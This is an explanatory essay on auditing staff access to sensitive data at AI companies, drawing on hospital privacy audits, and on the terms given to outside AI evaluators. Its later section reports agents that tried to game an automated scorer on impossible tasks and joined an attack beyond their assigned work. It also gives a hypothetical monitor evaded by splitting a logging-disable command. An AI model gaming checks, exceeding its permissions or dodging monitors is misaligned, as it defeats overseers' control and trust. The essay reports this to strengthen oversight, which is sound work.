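An access log is sensitive. An entry recording that an investigator opened a particular customer's account "for suspected extortion" could ruin an innocent customer if it leaked. An entry that names an unreleased checkpoint reveals that the checkpoint exists. If the system copies a user's message into the log to show reviewers what the employee saw, it creates a second copy of the user's data in a place designed to keep it permanently.

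The company can encrypt log entries and control which ones each reviewer can read. Schneier and Kelsey give each entry a type and derive its encryption key partly from that type. For example, the company could give someone reviewing emergency overrides the keys for override entries alone. The reviewer could still check that nobody had altered the other entries, because the hash chain is computed from the encrypted text.

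If the log contains a user's conversation, the company cannot keep its promise to delete it on request without breaking the proofs that the log is unaltered. The company can avoid this conflict by keeping the user's data out of the log from the start and recording only a hash of it there.

A plain hash isn't enough, because people can guess what went into it. Suppose the log contains the hash of a ten-digit account number. There are only 10 billion such numbers, and at a billion guesses a second, which a good graphics card can manage, trying them all takes ten seconds. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, rejects plain hashes of email addresses for the same reason. The company should therefore add a salt, which is a random number that nobody could guess:

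1. For each entry, the system generates a new 32-byte salt.
2. It stores the salt and the user's details in an ordinary database.
3. It writes H(salt, details) into the log.
4. An auditor with permission gets the salt and the details, and checks that they give the hash in the log.
5. When the user's data is due for deletion, the company erases the salt and the details, including any backups.

The hash stays where it was, so every proof still works. The log still shows that employee 2218 read something at 02:24:10, along with the stated reason and who approved it. Without the salt, even someone who guesses the user's account number cannot confirm the guess. Each entry needs its own salt, or erasing one user's salt would make everyone else's entries impossible to check too. Staff also have to keep names out of the reason field, unless the company hashes that field as well.

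Valsorda instead uses a keyed hash that only the operator can calculate but anyone can verify. When a user asks for deletion, the operator stops answering questions about their email address, so outsiders can no longer link the user to any entry. But the operator still has the key and could recreate the link at any time. Erasing a salt is therefore better for an AI company whose own staff are under suspicion.

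Once the details of an access are deleted, nobody can check what the employee read. The company therefore has to review the access while those details still exist, which may be only 30 days for a deleted chat, and keep them longer if a reviewer has opened a case. It also needs reliable backups until the details are deleted because, as Valsorda notes, an operator who loses the original data looks exactly like one who is hiding it.

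The company will also eventually need to delete old entries, and Crosby and Wallach found a way to do this without losing the proofs. The system labels each entry that the company must keep, such as those belonging to an open investigation, and includes the labels in the hashes above them. The company can then delete whole branches and prove that they contained no labelled entries. In one test, Crosby and Wallach removed 98% of a log of four million events and still had valid proofs for the rest. The company has to choose the labelling scheme when it starts the log, and auditors must finish any checks that depend on old entries before the company deletes them.

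An employee could also use deletion to hide misuse. An engineer who has read his ex-wife's messages might erase the salt for that entry and say that she had asked the company to delete her data. Every erasure should therefore have its own log entry, which gives the user's request as the reason and records the approval of someone other than the employee whose access the erased entry recorded.

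## Reviewing accesses after the fact

An access log shows that an employee opened a record, but someone still has to decide whether she should have. In hospitals, the privacy office reviews a small share of logged accesses and refers the improper ones for discipline.

The Minnesota Department of Health's *Minnesota Health Records Access Study* (2013) surveyed 212 hospitals and clinics, and 92% said they looked for improper access to electronic records. The most common trigger was a patient's complaint, which 87% acted on. Only 54% acted on alerts from their record system.

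### How a hospital privacy office works

Hospital privacy offices look for staff who may have opened records out of curiosity. Software compares employees' surnames, home addresses and departments with those of patients, and flags possible relatives, neighbours and colleagues. Many hospitals also monitor access to celebrities' records. Some in Minnesota set up Google alerts for medical cases in the local news to learn whose records staff might be tempted to open. Other checks are random, such as reviewing a fixed number of employees or records each month, but the Minnesota respondents found these inefficient.

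A flag or a complaint starts an investigation, which is mostly manual. The privacy officer first works out which systems to search, since the laboratory and the pharmacy may keep separate logs. She then picks out the accesses with no obvious purpose and reads the patient's chart to see who was providing treatment. The chart often leaves some accesses unexplained. For example, a nurse who opened it to help a colleague may have had no reason to write in it. The officer takes these cases to the employee's manager and human resources, who may interview the employee. Penalties go up to dismissal.

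One case can take several hours or days. It goes faster if the patient says whom they suspect, because the officer can then search for one name instead of reading hundreds of pages.

### Samples and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer checks a randomly chosen fraction s of all accesses, and m of the accesses are improper. The chance of including at least one improper access is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

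With s = 5%, this gives:

| Improper accesses | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

A random sample is therefore fairly good at catching someone who snoops every week but very bad at catching someone who does it once. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of ten improper accesses, the reviewer would need to check about 21% of the log. The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every case of snooping they check. If they recognise only half, the 40% chance falls to 22%.

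What the office samples also matters. If it samples 5% of employees and reads everything they opened, a snooper has a 5% chance of being selected, however many times he snooped. But if he is selected, the reviewer sees his whole pattern of behaviour, which a single access doesn't show.

Automatic detectors check every access but raise many false alarms. Take 10,000 accesses, of which 10 are improper, and a detector that catches 90% of improper accesses and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones:

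- True alerts: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False alerts: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
- Share of alerts that are true: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

The detector is still useful because checking its 109 alerts, at five minutes each, takes about nine hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000 accesses. But about 100 of those alerts are false, so an alert is a reason to ask about an access, not to accuse anyone. Catching all ten improper accesses would barely change the share of alerts that are correct, which is 8%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

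Real hospitals have far more alerts than this. Yan, Li and colleagues report in *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had about 1.8 million accesses and more than 30,000 alerts on a typical workday. Many accesses were repeats. When the researchers counted each pairing of employee and patient once a day, and looked only for shared surnames, departments, addresses and neighbourhoods, about 420 alerts a day remained, which would still take 35 hours to review at five minutes each.

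If an office can't check every alert and always starts with the most serious, staff can learn to exploit the order. For example, if celebrity records always come first, an employee can look up a neighbour and expect that nobody will check. In the researchers' simulations, a partly random order worked much better, and about 90 checks a day were enough to deter every potential snooper. That number depends on payoffs the researchers made up and on the assumption that snoopers know the policy and weigh the odds, which someone who opens an ex-wife's chart on impulse may not do.

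There is less evidence on whether the rules flag the right accesses. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined 8 million accesses from one week. High-risk patterns, such as opening a relative's or colleague's record, occurred more often than the researchers' theory predicted. Five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses. The rest weren't necessarily snooping, because a sixth reason might have explained many of them. The study therefore doesn't show how many snoopers the rules catch.

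### Explaining accesses from other records

Privacy offices can also set aside the accesses that have a good explanation and examine the rest. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, did this with about 4.5 million accesses logged over a week at the University of Michigan's health system.

Their software looks for a chain of records that connects the patient to the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her chart. If Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave, the same appointment explains Nick's access in two steps. The hospital had no list of who worked with whom, so the software inferred working groups from which employees opened the same patients' records. For example, it put some medical students in the psychiatric group, apparently because they were training there that week.

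| What the software could use | Accesses explained |
|---|---|
| Appointments, visits and documents involving that employee | 11% of first accesses |
| Also laboratory, medication and radiology records | 34% of first accesses |
| Combinations of two kinds of record | 51% of first accesses |
| Also working groups | 73% of first accesses |
| Appointments, visits, documents, working groups and earlier accesses by the same employee | Over 94% of all accesses |

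The results in every row but the first come from tests on the last day of the week. Even if 94% of the accesses in a log of 4.5 million needed no examination, about 270,000 would remain to examine.

The 94% is also less reassuring than it looks because it counts any repeat access as explained. If an employee snoops on a neighbour's chart on Monday, reading it again on Tuesday counts as explained. This is a serious gap, since in a later trial at another hospital, 313 of 326 repeat offences by unwarned employees involved the same patient as the first offence.

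Fabbri and LeFevre tested for false explanations by adding invented accesses that paired employees and patients at random. Real snoopers choose people they know, who may well be patients of the snooper's own department, so their accesses are probably more likely to be falsely explained than the random ones.

Fabbri later founded Maize Analytics, so he has a commercial interest in this approach. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, he says that a doctor may not write up a visit for 24 hours. An office that checks too soon will therefore flag doctors who are merely behind on their notes.

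Studies based on access logs rarely include a good check of their accuracy. Rule, Chiang and Hribar (2019), in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, reviewed 85 studies and found that 19 had validated their measures, nine of them by watching people work. These studies used logs to study clinical work, not to find snooping, but they show that logs can mislead. In one, the time staff spent on the record system was estimated from the log at 4.3 minutes per patient, but the true figure was 3.0. A reviewer should be wary of inferring from timestamps whether someone read a chart closely or only glanced at it.

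Studies of misuse have a similar weakness. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reviewed 18 studies that looked for anomalies or intrusions. Most used real data, but only eight reported how they established which behaviour was improper.

### Penalties and warnings

Regulators usually penalise the hospital, although courts have occasionally jailed the employee.

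| Case | What staff did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Huping Zhou, researcher at UCLA's health system, 2010 | Used the record system 323 times after learning that he would lose his job, opening the charts of colleagues and celebrities | Four months in prison |
| UCLA Health System, 2011 | Repeatedly opened celebrities' records | $865,500, paid by the health system |
| Haga Hospital, The Hague, 2019 | Dozens opened a television personality's record | €460,000, which a court later cut to €350,000 |
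| Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, Washington state, 2023 | 23 security guards opened 419 patients' records | $240,000, paid by the hospital |

The Yakima guards worked in the emergency department and used their own logins, according to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement*. The Hospitalist (2023) reported that they could see treatment notes. A security guard probably doesn't need those, and narrower permissions would have prevented much of the snooping without any review.

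These cases don't show whether penalties deter other employees. When the US health department announced the Yakima settlement, the director of its civil rights office called snooping by staff "a recurring issue across the healthcare industry" (Commins, 2023, *WA Hospital Fined $240K After Nosy ER Guards Probe Patient Records*).

The evidence for warnings is better. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) followed 444 employees whom a large academic medical center had caught opening records without permission. The center chose 219 at random and emailed them that night to say it had noticed the access and that unauthorized access violates privacy. It sent nothing to the other 225. Nobody faced discipline until the trial ended.

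| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Snooped again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Average number of improper accesses, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

This is a large effect for one email, and it suggests that many snoopers stop once they know somebody is watching. But the trial took place at a single institution, and Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The trial measured only repeat offences, so it doesn't show whether warnings prevent first offences. Some warned employees may also have switched to a method the monitoring system couldn't detect, such as using a colleague's login.

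A hospital can also warn people before they open the record, as break-glass screens do. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) suggests using such warnings selectively to make the most of limited review capacity. Suppose an office can check 10% of alerts. If it shows a warning for 20% of them and checks half of those, anyone who sees the warning faces a 50% chance of review instead of 10%, but nobody checks the other 80% of alerts. Warnings may also deter staff who need the record, and the researchers counted this as a harm. In simulations using 10 million real accesses, selective warnings did better than none, though the result depends on how the researchers valued each outcome.

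### Letting people see who looked

Patients can spot accesses that a privacy office would miss, because they know which employee is a former partner or a neighbour. In Estonia, patients can look up online who has viewed their health data.

Minnesota's legislature asked whether hospitals and clinics could offer something similar. The Minnesota Department of Health found that 73% could give a patient the log, but only 3% could produce an easy-to-read version. One health system's log for a four-day stay ran to more than 500 pages. Much of it would have been in code, and it would have listed billing clerks, dietary staff and auditors the patient had never met. Only 8% of respondents could hide or code employees' names in the log, which some wanted to do for their staff's safety.

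An AI company would find it much easier to show each user a list of when employees opened their conversations. Employees probably never open most users' conversations, so most lists would be empty. The rest might have one line, such as "A member of the safety team read this conversation on 3 May because an automated system flagged it." The company could replace each employee's name with a consistent code, so that users could tell if the same person repeatedly opened their conversations. A user who suspects a particular employee should be able to name that person and have the privacy office check.

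Without such a list, AI companies can't rely on complaints to reveal improper access, as hospitals do. A patient may hear her diagnosis from a neighbour and work out who leaked it, but a user will probably never know that a stranger has read their chat.

### What could explain a researcher's access

Hospitals can check most accesses to a patient's records against that patient's treatment. Safety researchers have no similar relationship with the people whose conversations they read, so an AI company has to create records to check their accesses against.

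An appointment is good evidence partly because somebody else usually made it, before the access and for another reason. A ticket that a researcher writes for herself is much weaker, and not very different from typing "urgency" into a hospital's override screen. The company should therefore match each access to a record that the person couldn't have created alone:

| Access | Record that could explain it | What would still look suspicious |
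|---|---|---|
| An incident responder opens a transcript | An incident number linked to a victim's report or an automatic alert | A transcript from an account the incident doesn't involve |
| A safety reviewer reads a flagged chat | The flag, and software that assigned the chat to that reviewer | A chat the reviewer found by searching for a name |
| A researcher reads sample conversations | An approved research question and a sample drawn by software | A conversation outside the sample |
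| An engineer loads a checkpoint | An approved experiment that names the checkpoint | An export, or a run after the experiment ended |
| An embedded evaluator reads internal documents | An agreed scope and dates | Bulk copying, or files about individual employees |

In the hypothetical night-time incident, the responder's 31 transcripts would easily pass this check because the victim's report and the network records both pointed to them. A person would review any access without such a match, and an earlier access by the same employee shouldn't count as an explanation.

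An access can match a ticket number and still be unnecessary. A researcher approved to study how a model responds to users in distress might read 300 conversations from her sample when 50 would have answered the question. Only someone who understands the research can judge that, so the privacy officer needs a researcher from another team to help with a few cases each month. Access by embedded evaluators is even harder to check, because they can't be expected to have a ticket for every document.

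AI companies can't easily copy the hospitals' rules about relatives and neighbours. A hospital already has its patients' addresses, whereas an AI company may know little more than a user's email address. Collecting the names of employees' relatives to check against its user list would be a new intrusion. Letting software choose which conversations a reviewer sees would be better. An employee who wants to read his sister's chats would then have to search for her by name, and every such search could trigger a review.

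The volume is also more manageable. In the extortion example, people read 120 of two million conversations. At five minutes each, a reviewer could check all 120 accesses in ten hours and wouldn't need to sample.

If an access has no matching ticket, the company could email the employee that night: "You opened transcript 17 today and we can't find a matching incident. Which one was it for?" An honest employee could answer in a minute, and anyone snooping would learn that the company had noticed. The wording should be neutral, because the hospital trial included only people who had been snooping and so provides no evidence of how innocent people react to an accusation.

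### Why review can't protect the weights

Review deters people by making them expect to lose more than they gain. If G is what someone gains by getting away with it, L is what they lose if caught, and p is the chance of being caught, a person who weighs the odds will be deterred when:

p × L > (1 − p) × G, which means p > G ÷ (G + L)

Suppose an employee would value reading a former partner's chats at $500, and losing his job would cost him $100,000. A 0.5% chance of being caught is enough to deter him. Now suppose somebody offers an engineer $10 million for a model's weights, and he expects a punishment equivalent to losing $5 million. To deter him, the chance of being caught has to exceed 67%. If he can leave the country before anyone reads the log, the expected punishment shrinks and the chance of being caught has to be even higher.

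A thief also needs to succeed only once, and random samples are worst at catching a single access. Even if a reviewer catches the export the next morning, the company can't undo the theft. It can't undo a snooper's reading of someone's chat either, but it can still stop the snooper from doing it again, as the warning emails did.

According to US prosecutors, Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. Google found the uploads months after they ended, when it searched his network history because of other suspicions. The search produced evidence for a prosecution, but the files had already left the company.

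Model weights need controls that can stop a theft before the file leaves the company, such as two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. Reviewers can support those controls by looking for signs that someone is preparing a theft, such as repeated refused exports, a test transfer of a small file, or an engineer who asks for access to a checkpoint just after resigning. After a theft, the company can use the access log to help work out which model it has lost and which accounts to close.

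### When the suspect is in charge

A privacy officer can review a junior researcher without much difficulty, but not the executive who sets her salary. The security team is also a poor choice to investigate itself, since it may run the log and know what the alerts miss. The company should settle who reviews whom before there is a suspect:

| Whose access is in question | Who reviews it |
|---|---|
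| A researcher or engineer | A privacy officer outside their chain of command |
| The privacy officer | Internal auditors |
| The security team | Internal auditors or an outside firm, using a copy of the log that the team can't alter |
| An executive | An outside firm that reports to board members with no management role |

Alerts about executives should go to the outside firm automatically, so that no employee has to decide whether to report a superior. The firm needs the power to suspend an executive's access during an investigation and to stop anyone from deleting relevant records. Its contract should prevent management from dismissing it without those board members' consent. The company still pays the firm, so this arrangement reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

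Reviewers also see sensitive material, so the log needs to record everything they open. Otherwise, privacy office staff could snoop without leaving a record.

### When review frightens honest researchers

In small Minnesota towns, clinic staff often have to open the records of friends and relatives because no one else is available to do the work. Some staff were "scared to perform their jobs" in case someone mistook this for snooping. The Minnesota Department of Health suggested better training and clearer definitions of unauthorised access.

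Safety researchers have an additional reason to worry, because their work may embarrass their employers. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic could search months of logs for a document she opened but didn't strictly need, and almost anyone who has worked on an open-ended investigation will have opened one. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. A researcher who expects such a search may stop following up unexpected findings, and the company will get no alert about the documents she chose not to open.

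The reviewer should decide only whether an access fitted its approved purpose, not whether the research was worthwhile or good for the company. Managers shouldn't be able to browse their staff's access histories. Any search of one person's history should require a written reason and approval from outside that person's chain of command, and the search should be logged.

Researchers also need a safe way to admit mistakes. If someone opens the wrong transcript and reports it within a day, the company could record the error and take no further action unless it keeps happening. Someone who follows an unexpected lead could add a sentence explaining why, and a reviewer who disagreed would tell them to ask first next time. The company would discipline only people who hid an access, lied about its purpose or used what they read for their own ends.

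## What outside evaluators may see and publish at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face shows that outsiders can learn a lot inside an AI company even when the company sets the terms. OpenAI chose what METR's investigators could look into and could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators still worked out most of what the agents had done.

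### What METR could establish

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July 2026. According to METR, this excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's internal inquiry and planned fixes.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the team transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on their main message board. It also let the team query AI models unusually fast to speed up the analysis. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in response to gaps that the investigators had listed in writing.

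The records were good enough to show what the agents were trying to do. Many had been given impossible tasks and looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, which led to the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

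Other findings are less certain. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to one organising agent. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. METR also doesn't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

The investigation provided much less evidence about whether something similar will happen again. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes address the causes. OpenAI had excluded its fixes from the investigation. The team also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, so the team's findings don't confirm OpenAI's account.

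METR also admits that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. METR writes that this pressure affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Better redaction rules can't remove the pressure as long as the company decides whether to invite the investigators back.

### The autumn agreements

The terms used to be much stricter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and classified both the testers' work and the contract terms as OpenAI's confidential information.

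Until recently, Anthropic could also block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report.

Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI followed on 16 November:

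| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Apollo Research: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Place and equipment | Anthropic's offices and hardware | OpenAI's premises; Transluce uses OpenAI's devices |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models and records selected for each assessment |
| Control over publication | No veto over conclusions, but a right to redact | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
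| Explaining redactions | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted material, and whether its findings depended on it | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

The comparison with Anthropic's risk assessors comes from a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

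OpenAI's arrangement divides the work among four organisations, whose tasks Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out with quotations from the parties:

- **Apollo Research** is checking whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will test whether training rewards this, whether demanding tests provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.
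- **Goodfire** will study model internals to help monitor and debug training.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let it test the company's monitoring systems again.
- **Transluce** will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

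Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public learns less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of how the scope of an evaluator's access can change. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning traces. They can also examine selected tests, many past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers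 will at least be able to see if a refusal was unreasonable.

### What happens to users' conversations

Neither company needs to show evaluators its customers' chats for most of this work. OpenAI's list of resources for its assessors includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not customers' conversations. At Anthropic, ordinary employees can't open consumer chats by default, so evaluators with similar access shouldn't be able to either.

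User data could still reach evaluators indirectly. OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless users opt out, so an evaluator who searches the training data may find something a user wrote. Monitoring records can also quote the conversation that triggered an alert. The company should remove personal details from the training data and monitoring records before an evaluator searches them, and the access log should record any conversation an evaluator opens.

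### Secrets and reputations

A company has good reasons to keep commercial secrets and details useful to attackers out of a public report. But a company with the right to redact these can also remove information that is merely embarrassing. One test is whether the company would still remove the information if it were flattering.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring system misses 30% of attempts to switch off logging. The misses happen when an agent splits the command into several parts, and the fault comes from an unpublished training method. The report can leave out the training method, which is a genuine secret. It should also leave out the command-splitting trick until the company has fixed the monitor. But it should include the 30% figure immediately, because the figure wouldn't help competitors or attackers much, and the company would have been happy to publish a figure of 1%.

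OpenAI's redactions in the August report mostly pass this test. OpenAI had part of an agent's name removed on intellectual property grounds, and it is hard to see how that could have protected the company's reputation. The limit of thirty raw reasoning snippets could also plausibly protect trade secrets, since competitors could learn from the raw text. Within that limit, METR could still quote an agent expressing delight at discovering other agents it was not supposed to know about.

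Anthropic's first use of its new redaction right is harder to judge. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers.

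This reason is believable, because evidence of faster research is likely to include the methods that made it faster. But readers can't check whether the reason is true. The missing evidence also matters more than usual here. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR was very uncertain about how to combine it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Cotra (2026), one of the July investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should see enough evidence to form their own view, though she accepts that they must trust evaluators not to lie. Companies could then learn from one another's safety work, she argues, scientists with different incentives could join the debate, and anyone could tell a careful evaluator from one that is merely friendly to the company. She concedes that intellectual property and limited staff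 time make complete openness impossible. Even the August report didn't include the prompts that its authors gave their AI assistants.

There is some evidence that Anthropic hasn't used redactions to suppress criticism. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that second conclusion even though Anthropic had reason to dislike it.

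The wording of the agreement is weaker than this result suggests, because it lets Anthropic redact any non-public information. Almost everything inside a company is non-public, including its mistakes. How well each rule separates secrets from embarrassment therefore depends on what else the evaluator can do:

| Rule | How it protects secrets | How it could protect reputation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts: written approval before publication | OpenAI can remove anything sensitive | OpenAI can block the whole report, and the terms are secret too |
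| Anthropic's earlier veto | Anthropic can remove anything sensitive | Anthropic can block the whole report |
| Anthropic's October terms: redaction without a veto | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | It can remove awkward evidence, but not METR's conclusion or the fact that it redacted something |
| Apollo's terms: no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed | It can call awkward evidence confidential, but Apollo can explain the effect |
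| Transluce's terms: no results about internal-only models | Competitors don't learn what an unreleased model can do | A serious problem stays hidden until OpenAI releases the model, or for good if it never does |

Apollo's rule is the best of these because it explicitly excludes an improper reason for redaction. It would be stronger if OpenAI also had to justify each redaction. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires something close to this for documents companies must publish about their safety work. Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

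The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is the hardest restriction to defend. One of the models in the July attack was internal, so a similar ban would have forced METR to leave much of that model's behaviour out of the August report. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a real safeguard, but customers, regulators and potential victims of another attack won't see them. OpenAI could keep an unreleased model's abilities confidential and still let Transluce publish a short statement that it had found a serious problem.

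Redactions should also expire, because a training method may be worth hiding for months but rarely for much longer in a fast-moving field. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts include a clause that ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Even two years is too long for evidence about risk, because the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

### What employees tell evaluators

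Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

This rule is fair in that an engineer may be guessing about another team's work, and a casual remark can look like an official admission in a published report. The rule also makes people more willing to speak freely. But it gives OpenAI some control over facts it may not want to confirm, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning. If OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, it should have to tell the evaluator whether the statement is false, confidential or unchecked. Apollo could then publish that answer without repeating the statement.

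Access to employees is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager's decision therefore can't raise it with Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

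OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know which employee to ask for.

Transluce first raises disagreements about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but not of the company itself. It should answer within days, because a two-week dispute would take up a third of Transluce's six-week pilot.

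### Money, friends and former colleagues

Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR's standard policy is to refuse payment, although it used about $400,000 of free model credits in the July investigation. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and temporary workspace. In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their results, and some declined.

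Being paid by a company doesn't always disqualify an evaluator, since banks pay their own auditors. The risk is that the evaluator comes to depend on the next contract. Free credits create a smaller risk of the same kind, because an evaluator may be unable to do the work without them.

Other commercial ties can matter more than the fee. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might receive another such offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

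Before METR's team moved in, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close personal ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw.

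METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November suggests that these ties don't prevent criticism. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, though it might face consequences under its contract or for breaking its public promises.

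Cooling-off periods address a narrower conflict by making people who move between a company and its evaluator wait before they work on, or for, the other side. OpenAI includes them in its protocols, along with disclosures of conflicts. They are relevant because Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, later worked at OpenAI. But long waiting periods would exclude many of the few people who understand these systems. Everyone should disclose conflicts, and anyone who would be judging their own recent work or a close colleague's should also have a waiting period.

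OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will see internal models. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce could guard against this by publishing how many of its candidates OpenAI rejected, and for which of these reasons.

### Altman's pledge

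On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access", which Anthropic had already promised. The November agreements are much narrower. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks the partners are credible, but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met the commitment.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

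Starting with a small pilot is sensible if a company is worried about leaks, and an evaluator with a precise question may not need wider access. But a small pilot is not a substitute for wider access, because evaluators limited to approved models, records and people are unlikely to come across unexpected problems.

The evaluators have accepted less than they asked for. In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. The next day, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. In November, Apollo agreed to scoped access. The compromise is defensible because Apollo can publicly explain the limits, which gives OpenAI a reason to loosen them next time.

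### Three dismissals

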